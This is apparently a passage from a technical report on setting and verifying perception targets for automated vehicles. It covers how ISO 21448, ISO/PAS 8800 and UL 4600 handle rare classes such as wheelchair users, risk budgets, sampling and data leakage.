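Here A is the acceptable rate of harm and R is the tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour. The three probabilities are that the behaviour occurs where it could hurt someone, that nobody can then control the situation, and that the result is severe enough to count. If hazardous behaviour occurs at random and the test may contain none, the required test length is

τ = −ln(1 − confidence) / R

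Suppose a driverless taxi is allowed to cause at most one serious injury per ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour), and the three probabilities multiply to 0.1. The taxi can then behave hazardously at most once per million hours. To show this with 95% confidence, the company needs about three million hours of driving without a hazardous event, which would take a hundred taxis running day and night more than three years.

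Putze and colleagues criticise the annex for treating only one hazardous behaviour at a time. In their example, sheets of ice fall from a truck. An automated car behind it could hit the ice because it followed too closely or swerved badly, and a developer has to add the two risks. They also object that the annex takes probabilities from field data, as if those probabilities did not depend on the system. A car that only drives itself in traffic jams will have a truck ahead more often than a car that drives itself everywhere. The same applies to rare classes, since a taxi that often serves a hospital will meet more wheelchair users than one would expect from national statistics.

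Patel and Jung (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* that ISO 21448 uses "performance targets" for system elements without defining the term. It usually means a limit on the errors of one element, such as the maximum share of pedestrians that a camera detector may miss. Without a definition, one supplier can count misses per video frame and another per pedestrian, and both can report that they met a 1% target.

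Annex C.6.3.2 of ISO 21448, also informative, connects the two levels by multiplying how often a triggering condition occurs by how often the system then fails. Betschinske and colleagues trace this method to Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*. Their example is a car that drives at constant speed on a straight road and brakes for stationary objects. If the road has fewer than 0.01 objects per kilometre and the car fails to brake for fewer than 0.001 of them, it will have fewer than

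0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

collisions per kilometre, which meets a target of one in 100,000 km. If the developer establishes each of the two figures with 97.5% confidence, the result holds with at least 95% confidence.

The failure probability in this calculation applies to a whole approach to an object, during which the detector processes many frames. Vaicenavicius and colleagues do not assume that errors in successive frames are independent. They use the worst case, in which the probability of missing the object in every frame equals the lowest miss probability of any single frame. This suits rare objects, because whatever makes a wheelchair hard to recognise in one frame remains in the next. If a detector misses wheelchair users in 10% of frames, the probability that it misses a user in all of ten frames is 10⁻¹⁰ if the errors are independent and 10% if they always fall on the same wheelchairs.

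### What the three standards prescribe

None of the three standards prescribes a maximum miss rate, and neither the official previews nor the published accounts of their clauses mention a mandatory target for each object class.

A quantitative approach is optional in ISO 21448. Putze and colleagues found that Clauses 6, 7 and 9, which cover hazards, triggering conditions and the validation strategy, never require a developer to quantify risk. The word "shall" appears only in each clause's subsection on objectives, and they call those objectives abstract and unspecific.

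However, Clause 7 contains a test that could protect small groups. The system's response to triggering conditions is acceptable if the residual risk is below the acceptance criterion and no known scenario could lead to an "unreasonable risk for specific road users". The 2019 text referred to a particular vehicle instead of specific road users, so the new wording applies more directly to groups such as wheelchair users. But the test covers only known scenarios, and ISO gives no figure for when a risk to specific road users becomes unreasonable.

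ISO/PAS 8800 addresses performance targets in three subclauses. Subclause 8.6 covers the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments in the assurance argument, 9.5.4 covers limiting how often output insufficiencies such as missed detections occur, and 9.5.5 covers metrics, measurements and threshold design. All three subclauses are separate from the "general requirements" in 8.3 and 9.3, so they probably serve mainly as guidance, and each project chooses its own values.

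According to Patel and Jung, ISO/PAS 8800 requires the developer to identify when an AI system fulfils its safety requirements in only part of the input space and report this to the team responsible for the larger system. This could expose a weakness hidden by average performance, but it helps wheelchair users only if the developer has tested the system on them as a separate part of the input space.

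A worked example from Qualcomm in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan et al., 2026) follows ISO/PAS 8800 to derive requirements for software that decides whether a car is on a road where hands-off driving is permitted. The software must be right at least 99% of the time in ordinary day and night driving and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. Its accuracy must not differ by more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, or between dry and wet roads. BSI's stop-sign example also has targets.

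The limit on differences between areas is useful because it prevents good results in cities from hiding poor results in the countryside, but it is fairly loose. Software that is 99% accurate in cities and 97% accurate in rural areas meets the limit, even though it makes errors three times as often in rural areas. The limit covers places and road conditions but not kinds of road user.

The other two limits show why a target needs a unit. The software must produce at least five confidence scores a second, or 180,000 in ten hours. At an error rate of 1%, 1,800 of those outputs would be wrong, far more than one. Both limits can hold only if they count different things, such as single outputs in one case and sustained errors in the other.

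Abbaspour and colleagues present the example as a proof of concept. They propose to estimate the vehicle's risk in testing, compare it with a target such as one undesired event per million kilometres, and tighten the requirements if the risk is too high. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 km, so the vehicle would meet that target only if at most one in a thousand false classifications led to an undesired event.

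UL 4600 also doesn't specify the target value. It requires false negative and false positive rates, but a developer could set a strict limit for wheelchair users or a single limit for all objects, and would have to defend either choice. Putze and colleagues say UL 4600 has many more "shall" statements than ISO 21448. Those statements put more pressure on the developer to produce an argument.

### Sharing a risk budget between classes

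With many object classes, the developer has to add up the harm from missing each of them. Let λ be how often the vehicle meets a class, q the probability that it misses an object of that class during an encounter, and s the chance that such a miss causes harm. The sum must not exceed the risk budget B, the part of the tolerable risk that the developer sets aside for missed objects:

λ₁q₁s₁ + λ₂q₂s₂ + … + λₙqₙsₙ ≤ B

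As an illustration, suppose the taxi company sets aside a tenth of its 10⁻⁷ per hour, so that B is 10⁻⁸ per hour. For a fleet of 1,000 taxis that each drive 5,000 hours a year, that is one person harmed every 20 years. Let s be 0.1 for every class. If a single class could use the whole budget, its miss probability could be at most B/(λs).

| Classes sharing the budget | Encounters with each class | Highest miss probability q | Chance of harm per encounter |
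|---|---|---|---|
| One | Once in 1,000 hours | 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 100,000 |
| One | Once in 100,000 hours | 10⁻² | 1 in 1,000 |
| A thousand, with equal shares | Once in 100,000 hours | 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The target for a class taken alone becomes looser as the class becomes rarer. The taxi may miss one in a hundred people from the class it meets once in 100,000 hours, but only one in ten thousand from the class it meets a hundred times as often. Each member of the rarer class then faces a hundred times the risk whenever a taxi approaches. If the taxi meets a class less than once in ten million hours, the detector could miss every member and still stay within the budget.

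The third row of the table shows that rare classes matter when there are many of them. A thousand of them together account for one encounter every 100 hours, so each needs a much stricter target than it would alone. If an engineer allots the entire permitted risk to each class, the total risk could exceed the permitted level a thousandfold even when every target is met.

But the shares don't have to be equal. The company could accept a miss probability of 10⁻³ for wheelchair users, a hundred times the figure in the third row. This would use a tenth of the budget, which the company could offset by lowering the miss probability of the other 999 classes by about 10%. Nothing in the formula distinguishes this plan from one with equal shares.

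If s is the same for every class, the left side of the formula is the average miss probability over all encounters, multiplied by the number of encounters per hour and by s. A risk budget is therefore another average. It is still better than overall recall, because engineers have to write down λ, q and s for every class to calculate it, and they can give a higher s to people who are less able to get out of the way. Raising s from 0.1 to 0.5 for wheelchair users would make their target five times stricter. Readers have to check the separate terms to find a weakness in a rare class, because the total does not show it.

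### Splitting the budget by scenario and condition

A developer can also divide the budget by situation rather than by class. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021), a safety case template from the University of Waterloo and the supplier DENSO, divides it among the situations in which a perception error could cause a crash. One such situation is a left turn across oncoming traffic, where the car may turn too early if it misses an approaching vehicle in enough frames. The developer bounds the risk from each situation by multiplying how often it arises, how often dangerous errors occur in it, and how often those errors end in a crash.

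The template sets aside part of the budget for crashes that fit none of the listed situations. It suggests that the size of this part could be based on an American classification of pre-crash scenarios, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes and leaves out 0.6%. The template states that this figure comes from crashes by human drivers. Like other accident records, it is therefore a weak guide to rare objects.

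The template then splits the error rate by conditions that affect only perception, such as rain, low light, or an object's colour, shape and size:

error rate = sum over conditions of (error rate in the condition × share of scenes with the condition)

Suppose 1% of crossing scenes take place at dusk, and the detector fails in one in 100 of them. In the other 99%, it fails in one in 100,000. The overall failure rate is about 1.1 in 10,000, and dusk scenes account for more than 90% of it. Engineers would need to see the dusk and non-dusk contributions separately to know that they should improve detection at dusk.

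The method can treat an unusual body shape as its own condition, so it can also handle wheelchair users. But it puts every scene that matches none of the listed conditions into a "nominal" group. If wheelchair users aren't listed, their scenes go into that group, where failures to detect them are hard to notice among the results for thousands of ordinary pedestrians.

At the lowest level, Salay and colleagues score the detector on test frames from one situation and one condition, and count only the errors that could contribute to a crash. For example, they may count a missed vehicle only if it is within 20 metres. They contrast these metrics with recall and mean average precision, which count every departure from the labels as an error, dangerous or not.

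Their allowance for small samples needs care with rare classes. It adds a margin to the measured error rate m from N frames, equal to

z × √(m(1 − m)/N)

where z depends on the chosen confidence. They consider the approximation adequate for more than 30 frames. But if the detector makes no errors in 40 frames of wheelchair users, m is zero and so is the margin, and the formula gives an upper limit of zero. An exact calculation, with the frames treated as independent, gives an upper limit of about 7% at 95% confidence. The formula is therefore most misleading where a developer has few examples and no observed misses.

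Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, handle scarce data more openly. They divide the ODD into situations, such as rain at night with little wind, and keep a separate estimate of the detector's reliability in each. They also calculate an overall figure in which each situation counts according to how often it occurs. Every estimate carries an explicit uncertainty,

u = W / (n + W)

where n is the number of observations and W is a constant, typically 2 when the only outcomes are success and failure. With no observations, the uncertainty is 1. After eight it is 0.2, and after 1,998 it is 0.001. A situation with little data thus remains visibly uncertain instead of borrowing confidence from the rest.

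Herd and colleagues tried the method on a camera detector trained on BDD100K, a set of driving images, and reported detailed results for people. The method revealed local weaknesses and data gaps that a single overall failure probability hid. Their situations describe surroundings such as weather and light, so a developer would still have to add the kind of person as another dimension. Each added dimension multiplies the number of situations and leaves less data for each.

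Patel and Jung cite Hofmeister and Kinalzyk (2023), who trace acceptance criteria to performance targets within an ISO 21448 process, and Reisgys, Joos and Fricke (2025), who break a quantitative acceptance criterion down into verification and validation targets. Abbaspour and colleagues draw on Hofmeister and Kinalzyk to describe validation targets for separate classes of scenario, which a developer can check in simulation, on a test track or on the road. *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of collision severity to help derive perception requirements, on the grounds that ISO 21448 offers "minimal quantitative guidance".

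A second sensor can loosen the target for the camera. Betschinske and colleagues describe an informative example in ISO 21448 in which the function stays safe as long as at least one of several independent channels works. If the vehicle may miss one wheelchair user in 10,000 and the lidar independently misses one in 100, the camera may also miss one in 100. If both sensors tend to miss the same people, the camera's target has to be much stricter. The developer therefore needs evidence that the sensors' misses are independent for the rare class, and evidence from cars and standing pedestrians is a poor substitute.

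### Which misclassifications matter

A detector can also find an object and give it the wrong label. Mori, Brown and Peters (2023), in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, argue that the danger depends on which two classes are confused and in which direction. Mistaking a tree for a pole may have no consequences, but mistaking a person for a pole may be critical. Mistaking a child for a dog may be worse than mistaking a dog for a child, since a car that classifies a dog as a child will at least drive cautiously around it. Mean average precision does not account for these differences in severity.

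Mori and colleagues derive their classes from what the law requires a driver to do. They list each duty in the German road traffic regulations and the objects it concerns. At a pedestrian crossing, for example, vehicles must let pedestrians cross. Grouping objects by the set of duties each calls for produced 39 legal categories arranged in seven levels.

They then considered how severe a collision would be and how erratically the object might move, which added six categories. The categories separate road users with little protection, such as pedestrians and cyclists, from people in cars, and obstacles likely to injure a car's occupants from harmless ones. Finally, they added familiar categories from the legal text and driving datasets to make the result easier to label and recognise. The legal and safety categories only partly matched those of common datasets.

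This approach offers a way to handle objects that no dataset has labelled. A detector that cannot tell a donkey from a horse may still place it among animals that could move erratically, so that the car brakes. The developer can also see which distinctions need a strict target and which do not matter for safety. Confusing a wheelchair user with a standing pedestrian may be tolerable if the car stops for both, but confusing a wheelchair user with a static obstacle may not be. The road sweeper described earlier registered people as static obstacles and steered around them when it should have waited.

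To account for misclassifications in the risk-budget formula, the developer replaces the product q × s for a class with a sum over its possible wrong labels, each with its own probability and chance of harm. If the detector mistakes wheelchair users for static obstacles in 1% of encounters and this causes harm one time in 20, the error contributes 0.0005 per encounter. If it mistakes them for cyclists in 5% of encounters but this causes harm only one time in 1,000, the error contributes 0.00005, a tenth as much.

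The categories are based on reasoning about one country's law, and Mori and colleagues say the categories' usefulness for driving still needs validation. They also warn that the distance between two categories in the hierarchy is only a limited guide to how serious it would be to confuse them. A developer would have to estimate how likely each important confusion is to cause harm, perhaps by injecting the error into simulated drives.

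### Separate minimum levels for vulnerable groups

Because a risk budget can leave a small group badly protected, some developers and researchers favour setting a minimum performance level for each group as well as a limit on total risk. Koopman argues that reducing total harm does not justify shifting risk onto vulnerable road users. On this view, a taxi service that saved many car occupants but hit more wheelchair users than human drivers do would not be acceptably safe, even with a positive risk balance.

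A minimum level could take the form of a limit on the risk to a person in any one encounter:

q × s ≤ r for every group

If r is 10⁻⁵ and s is 0.1, the vehicle may miss at most one in 10,000 members of any group, however rarely it encounters them. The limit on the total would still apply, so a group that the vehicle encounters very often might need a stricter target.

This idea has support in the standards. The Clause 7 test in ISO 21448 treats unreasonable risk to specific road users as a separate reason to reject a system, and a value of r would make that test quantitative. Vaicenavicius and colleagues mention that targets for individual components can make it more practical to argue for both fairness and overall safety. Fraunhofer notes that quantitative risk criteria typically cover only some safety properties, which leaves room for a second criterion alongside the total.

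Apart from fairness, a minimum level is also useful because encounter rates change. The risk budget requires a rate for each class, and that rate changes when the taxi company opens a new route or more wheelchair users move to the area. Patel and Jung show that an average error over conditions cannot exceed the error in the worst condition. A detector that meets the limit in every condition, or for every group of people, will therefore meet it under any mix of them, as long as its performance within each one stays the same.

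The main objection is the amount of evidence required. If a test contains no misses, a developer needs about 3/q independent encounters to support a miss probability of q with 95% confidence. That is about 300 encounters for the loose target of 10⁻² and 30,000 for the strict target of 10⁻⁴. The fleet of 1,000 taxis would meet a class seen once in 100,000 hours about 50 times a year, so it would need six years to meet the loose target and 600 years to meet the strict one. Developers can shorten this by seeking out or staging encounters, and Patel and Jung note that over-recording a rare condition is a legitimate way to gather evidence about it, even though it distorts the overall average. But 30,000 independent encounters with wheelchair users would still be very hard to collect.

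Another objection is that engineers could save more people by spending the same effort elsewhere. If s is the same for both classes, cutting the miss probability by 0.001 for a class met once in 1,000 hours prevents a hundred times as much harm as the same cut for a class met once in 100,000 hours. This is a serious argument for someone who cares only about total harm. Koopman's position implies that other things matter too, and no calculation can settle that disagreement. In practice, the objection is weaker when the rare class has a much higher miss probability, because the first few hundred training examples may bring a large improvement for little effort.

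A strict minimum can also shift risk back to other people. If engineers lower the confidence threshold to find more wheelchair users, the extra false detections can cause needless braking and rear-end collisions, so a minimum level for wheelchair users has to come with a limit on false braking. But a limit on false detections alone can lead to missed objects. In Patel and Jung's experiments with a lidar car detector, thresholds that still met a 1% limit on false detections after conditions changed also discarded most of the correct detections. They conclude that a safety argument using such a threshold needs a second target for missed objects.

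The hardest question is which groups should have a minimum performance level. Wheelchair users are an obvious group, but so are wheelchair users at dusk, and children in wheelchairs at dusk. Each division makes poor performance harder to hide but leaves fewer examples to test, until there are too few to support any useful limit.

Minimum levels are easiest to justify for recognisable groups of people, because the objection to an unequal share of risk applies only to people. Restricting the minimums to these groups would shorten the list from thousands of object classes to perhaps a few dozen. It would also make sense to set each minimum for the whole vehicle, so that a developer could meet it with a lidar that stops the car for any obstacle, even if the camera cannot recognise a wheelchair. The developer would still have to choose r and defend it in the safety case, because none of the three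 standards gives a value.

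## Collecting data for classes that seldom appear

A target for detecting wheelchair users is of little use until the developer has enough recordings of them to train the detector and enough others to test it. Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers datasets.

### What Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 requires

Hawkins (2025) lists the clause's "shall" statements in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide for BSI. The developer must define a life cycle for the datasets behind an AI system, from gathering the data to maintaining them after release. The life cycle must allow for iteration, so that a weakness seen on the road can lead to new data. It must also include safety analyses that look for insufficiencies in the dataset, their root causes, and their potential to violate an AI safety requirement. The dataset requirements must then address those insufficiencies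 and specify countermeasures.

According to ISO's table of contents, this safety analysis takes up about six of the clause's 16 pages, more than any other step. Later steps include verification and validation. Verification checks whether the dataset meets its written requirements, for example whether it contains the 500 wheelchair users the team specified. Validation checks whether the dataset is fit for its purpose, and may show that 500 is too few.

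Clause 11 also requires developers to trace dataset requirements to AI safety requirements. Abbaspour and colleagues, who wrote the hands-off driving example described earlier, say the link should work in both directions. An engineer can then start from "detect people on crossings" and find the data meant to support it, or start from a set of dusk recordings and find the requirement they were collected for. But tracing reveals a missing class only if a safety requirement mentions it. If the requirement lists only "pedestrians" and the dataset has plenty of them, the trace looks complete even if none of them uses a wheelchair.

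*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a framework also from Qualcomm, lists nine safety properties of datasets that ISO/PAS 8800 describes: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Completeness means that the data cover the whole input space, including safety-critical scenarios. A dataset without night images is incomplete if the vehicle is meant to drive at night. Independence means that information doesn't leak from one dataset to another, as it does when neighbouring video frames are split between the training and test sets.

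None of the requirements Hawkins lists sets a minimum number of examples per class. The clause requires developers to search for gaps in the data, which a dataset average would not prompt them to do, but lets them decide how large a gap is tolerable.

### Training data under ISO 21448 and UL 4600

ISO 21448's annex on machine learning, D.2, is informative, so it sets no requirements for training data. UL's *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that ISO 21448 does not address the development life cycle of machine-learning models. ISO wrote ISO/PAS 8800 partly to fill that gap. According to ISO, the document builds on the concepts in D.2 with guidance on safety requirements, safety analyses and evidence.

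The withdrawn 2019 version also kept the subject in an informative annex, "Implications for off-line training" (ISO, 2019). *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) found one piece of advice on data collection there: developers should follow safety standards and try to reduce hazards "such as unintended bias or distortion in the collected data". That wording does little to protect rare classes, because a dataset with almost no wheelchair users may match the traffic it came from and so not be distorted.

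Under UL 4600, a developer with few recordings of wheelchair users has to argue in the safety case that the resulting risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 requires the developer to look for the gap in the dataset first. A company that follows both would use the analysis from Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 as evidence in its UL 4600 safety case.

### How seldom the classes appear

In *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) measured how rare such classes are. The team, from Mercedes-Benz and Esslingen University of Applied Sciences, combined 11 existing driving datasets into a collection of 423,798 frames and had people label 90 rare classes. The classes include donkeys, firefighters, wheelchairs, wheeled walkers and people with sticks or crutches. Cats and dogs are also included because they appear in few driving frames.

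Each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images, and some appear in fewer than 50. Only one of the 11 sources, a large traffic-sign dataset, contains all 90 classes. The team found only 56 of them in the training and validation images from nuScenes, a widely used dataset that contributed 80,314 frames. A developer who relied on those images would have no examples of the other 34.

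Labelling took eight months. Annotators spent an average of more than a minute on each of the 424,000 images, or over 7,000 hours in total, and at least two reviews followed. A company with a fleet records far more frames than that and cannot inspect them all this way.

### Searching recordings for rare objects

Image retrieval is a cheaper way to find rare objects in existing recordings. A retrieval model converts the query and every image into lists of numbers, then ranks the images by how closely their numbers match the query's. In SearchAD, the query is either a few phrases, such as "a person walking with their rollator", or five example pictures.

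Embacher and colleagues score each ranking by average precision, which is 100% when all the relevant images come first. NARADIO, the best of eight models with text queries, averaged 14.27% over the 90 classes. The best average with picture queries was 8.31%.

A second measure, for a class with 40 test images, is the share of those 40 that appear in the model's top 40 results. NARADIO averaged 17.9%, or about seven images. Someone browsing the test set of roughly 79,000 images at random would have to look at about 14,000 to find seven, so even this weak search saves a great deal of labour.

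But scores varied widely between classes. NARADIO scored 40.9% for deer and 0.1% for donkeys. It scored 7.3% for firefighters, while a related model, RADIO, scored 41.5%. Every model scored highest on at least one class, which suggests that a developer should search with several models and combine the results.

Retrieval also works less well for small objects. Another model, BLIP2, scored 13.5% on the largest third of objects and 1.5% on the smallest third. This could bias the collection, because a team that retrieves images of wheelchair users will mostly get people who are close and appear large, while the detector probably has more trouble with those who are distant and appear small. Models also confuse related things. Searches for cows returned traffic signs with a cow on them, and models mistook a dirty windscreen for fog.

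Training on the SearchAD labels raised BLIP2's score for text queries from 9.1% to 12.1%, without tuning the training settings. These results are for openly available models that search quickly. BLIP2 took 5.6 seconds to search the test set, or 0.3 seconds with an index, while a slower model that processes each image together with the query took more than 20 hours. The strongest general-purpose models of late 2026 would probably find more if a company paid to run them on every frame, but Embacher and colleagues did not test them.

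### Recording, simulating and repeating rare cases

A company can also record the class by sending cars to places such as hospital entrances, or by staging the scene and controlling the light, the parked van and the distance. The images are real, and the team knows exactly what each one shows. But staged recordings are expensive and tend to show the same few people, wheelchairs and streets. Abbaspour and colleagues treat route planning as a series of decisions in which each trip should cover as many missing conditions as possible in the fewest kilometres. They count the costs of driving, storage, labelling and training.

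Customers' cars cover far more ground than test cars, but they cannot upload everything they record. Embacher and colleagues consider large-scale collection from customer cars infeasible without filters that recognise the desired objects. For a rare class such as wheelchair users, this is circular, since the filter would have to recognise the people that the detector misses. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a "data flywheel", in which a company flags its model's errors in use, corrects the labels, retrains the model and sends it back to the vehicles. This has a similar weakness, because the company can flag a missed wheelchair user only if another signal contradicts the camera's output, such as a lidar detection or the driver braking.

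Simulators can generate a thousand images of a wheelchair user behind a van at dusk, from any angle, without endangering anyone. Abbaspour and colleagues see synthetic data as a way to fill gaps in real data, but caution that it may lack the complexity of real roads. Augmentation, which alters the brightness, scale or noise of existing images, costs even less. It can make a daylight scene look dim, but if the original images show 50 wheelchairs, the altered copies show the same 50. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the choice of method to the developer. ISO's August 2024 draft covered augmentation in Annex G, which is informative and so sets no requirements.

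The cheapest method is oversampling, in which engineers show the detector the same rare frames more often during training or give errors on them more weight. This keeps the common classes from dominating training. But it adds no information, and a detector that sees one wheelchair a thousand times may learn to recognise only that wheelchair.

### Matching the road or having enough rare cases

Two of the nine properties, representativeness and completeness, conflict when a class is rare. Suppose a company can afford to label 100,000 frames. If it picks them at random from its drives, classes will appear in the dataset about as often as they do on the road, and a class that appears in one frame in 1,380 will appear in about 72 of them. To get 5,000 frames of that class this way, the company would have to label 6.9 million frames, which would take 115,000 hours at a minute each. In practice,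 it deliberately adds frames of the rare class, which makes the class more common in the dataset than on the road.

For training, this is mostly a good trade. A detector that sees 72 wheelchair users among 100,000 frames loses very little by ignoring them. But a detector trained on many wheelchair users will also expect many of them. Let t be their share of objects in the training set and s their share on the road. If the detector's confidence scores are accurate for the training mix, and wheelchair users and other objects look the same in both places, then

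odds on the road = odds in training × [s / (1 − s)] ÷ [t / (1 − t)]

If the class makes up 5% of the training data (t) but only 0.05% of what the car encounters on the road (s), a detection that scored 90% in training has only about an 8% chance of being correct on the road. A taxi company may accept some false detections, since missing a person is worse than braking unnecessarily, or its engineers can use the formula to correct the scores.

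The mix also affects test results. Suppose a detector finds 90% of wheelchair users and mistakes one in 1,000 other objects for a wheelchair user.

| Wheelchair users as a share of test objects | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (rare cases added) | 90% | 98% |
| 0.05% (as on the road) | 90% | 31% |

Recall doesn't depend on how common wheelchair users are in the test set, because it is calculated only from the wheelchair users. A test set with added rare cases is therefore suitable for measuring how often the detector misses them, whereas a set with the natural mix might contain too few. Precision falls as wheelchair users become rarer, so a developer who reports it from the enriched set will greatly underestimate how often the taxi brakes unnecessarily. The practical solution is to keep both test sets and not average their results.

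The sources differ on how to split the data. Hawkins would ideally have equal numbers of examples of every class in the development data, but considers this undesirable in the verification data. Abbaspour and colleagues describe splits that keep the proportion of each label the same in the training and test sets, although they also want challenging and rare scenarios in the test set. Proportional splits work badly for the rarest classes because they leave so few images for testing. If a fifth of the images go to the test set, a class with fewer than 50 images will have fewer than ten there.

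SearchAD shows how unreliable such small samples are. The model MetaCLIP2 scored 100% for firefighters on the validation images but 6.9% on the test images. It apparently scored 100% because only one validation image showed firefighters and the model ranked it first.

Collections of selected rare scenes avoid the shortage but have their own bias. Embacher and colleagues point out that a team that selects scenes by looking for objects on a predefined list may leave out difficult examples that the selection method failed to recognise. The team can recover those examples only by labelling the discarded frames.

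### How a dataset can seem sufficient when it isn't

Sometimes a dataset's images contain a rare class that its labels omit. EuroCity Persons, one of the datasets in SearchAD, originally had eight classes, but the SearchAD annotators found 76 of their 90 rare classes in its training and validation images. A team could not have learned this by counting the original labels. UL gives a similar example for ISO/PAS 8800, in which an incomplete specification leaves a certain kind of animal out of the training set, and the model then misses or misclassifies that animal on the road.

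Class labels can also make counts misleading. Embacher and colleagues found "Traffic cone", "Cone", "Cones" and "Construction Cone" as separate classes in OpenAD, an automatically labelled dataset, so each class looks rarer than the object is. Merging classes can hide scarcity. The BSI example combines scarce wildlife warning signs into one class, so the counts look balanced but no longer show which sign is scarce. SearchAD's catch-all labels, such as "other" animals, are a useful precaution because annotators can use them for objects that nobody listed.

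Another common mistake is to count frames as if they were separate examples. A camera that records ten frames a second takes 50 pictures of a wheelchair user who is in view for five seconds, so a dataset with 250 such pictures may show only five people. If engineers then assign a random fifth of the frames to the test set, almost every encounter will have frames in both the training and test sets. The detector can then achieve high recall for the class by recognising the particular people, chairs and streets it saw in training.

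Abbaspour and colleagues describe two remedies for this leakage. The first is to find near-duplicates across the sets by comparing perceptual hashes, which are compact fingerprints of the images. The second is to split the data by location. They cite research on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two datasets used for mapping, whose training and test sets often cover the same locations. Performance dropped significantly when the researchers separated the locations. For rare classes, splitting by person or encounter would also make sense. The number of independent recordings a test then needs depends on the target.

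Synthetic images can also leave out whatever makes the detector miss real objects, which is harder to notice. Suppose the detector misses wheelchair users at dusk because dark clothing blends into a dark seat. If the simulator gives every figure bright clothing, training on ten thousand new images won't fix the problem, but a test on similar images will show high recall. One check is to recreate in the simulator a real scene in which the detector missed someone. If the detector finds the simulated person, the simulation probably lacks whatever caused the miss. At least part of the test set for each rare class should be real images, whatever the training data.

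### Analysing the gaps

ISO/PAS 8800 recommends safety analysis when a team writes the dataset requirements, again when it designs the dataset, and again when it builds the dataset. Abbaspour and colleagues propose four established methods for this analysis. The third column below shows them applied to the taxi that misses a wheelchair user.

| Method | How it works | Applied to wheelchair users | Main limitation |
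|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | Experts apply guidewords such as "No", "Less" and "Wrong" to the dataset | No wheelchair users at dusk; fewer partly hidden ones than planned; a wheelchair with the label "bicycle" | Takes much labour and depends on the experts' judgement |
| Fault tree analysis (FTA) | Engineers start from a hazard and work back to its causes | The taxi doesn't brake because the detector missed a seated person, because the recording routes avoided hospitals | Someone must already have identified the hazard |
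| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | Engineers ask how each part or production step could fail | An annotator skips a half-hidden wheelchair, so training treats it as background | Can miss interactions between failures |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Engineers look for unsafe decisions in the wider process | The team retrains on new data with fewer wheelchair users and releases the model without retesting that class | Produces many scenarios that are hard to rank |

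HAZOP is most useful for this problem at the start, when experts can use the guide word "No" to consider what the dataset lacks. They still need a list of things to apply it to, such as the triggering conditions from the earlier analysis or the 90 class names in SearchAD.

The framework's sample requirements are much weaker than its methods. One requires at least 2,200 frames in the real-world test dataset, and another requires at least 10,000 annotated images for training and validation. Abbaspour and colleagues illustrate how to verify the second by checking that 10,000 images pass and 9,999 fail. The figures are there to demonstrate test technique and are not recommended totals, but both requirements count images without regard to class. If a class appears in one frame in 1,380, a random set of 2,200 frames will contain one or two images of it on average, and a set with none would still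 meet the requirement.

A requirement that protected wheelchair users would name them as a class and measure the data in separate encounters instead of frames. It would also state how many encounters must take place at dusk or behind an obstacle, and forbid the same person from appearing in both training and test data. An engineer could check all of this by counting if the annotators recorded the class, the conditions and which frames belong to the same encounter.

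## A published ISO/PAS 8800 example followed from requirement to test

Hawkins's guide for BSI follows one component through ISO/PAS 8800, from its safety requirements to a test result. The component is a neural network that finds and classifies traffic signs in a self-driving vehicle's camera images. Hawkins, of the University of York, wrote the guide in January 2025 as an illustration. It leaves out some of ISO/PAS 8800's requirements and shows a single pass through a process that a real project would repeat many times. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example to explain AMLAS, York's method for building a safety case for machine learning, and is clearer in places.

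### Three requirements for stop signs

The example concentrates on stop signs. Engineers first decide how many the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparing it with a careful and competent driver. They use the number of stop signs on a typical route to work out the acceptable chance of missing any one of them. They then consider the camera's frame rate, the number of detections the vehicle needs before it acts, and its braking distance.

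Three requirements follow. The network must detect a stop sign on the vehicle's path in 95% of frames where the sign is within 80 metres. It must not report a nonexistent stop sign in 1% or more of frames. It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The 1% figure comes from Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues. Hawkins's guide instead says the network shall not detect an absent sign "with a probability > 99% per frame". Read literally, that would allow false detections in almost every frame.

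The guide doesn't include the permitted number of misses per 1,000 miles, so a reader can't check that 95% follows from that number. ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't fill this gap. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken the vehicle's risk criterion down into requirements for the AI component.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through this kind of derivation for an aircraft system that warns pilots about "No Entry" signs during taxiing. The system is allowed to miss confirming a sign in at most two of 10,000 taxi operations. It has time to process 12 images of the sign and must detect it in at least six. If the network misses the sign in 10% of images, and the misses are independent, it would miss seven or more of the 12 about five times in 100,000. A recall of 90% per image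 then meets the requirement.

However, if the misses all fall on the same signs, the system fails for one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. The 95% requirement for stop signs has the same weakness. A car at 50 km/h covers 80 metres in just under six seconds, or about 58 frames at ten frames a second. One network with a 5% miss rate could miss about three frames on each approach, which is probably harmless, while another could miss all 58 frames for one sign in 20. Both networks pass if engineers calculate the percentage over all frames together.

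### Turning three limits into one score

Hawkins next converts the three requirements into one that machine-learning engineers can test, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. This is better than a single score for all signs, in which good results on speed-limit signs could compensate for missed stop signs.

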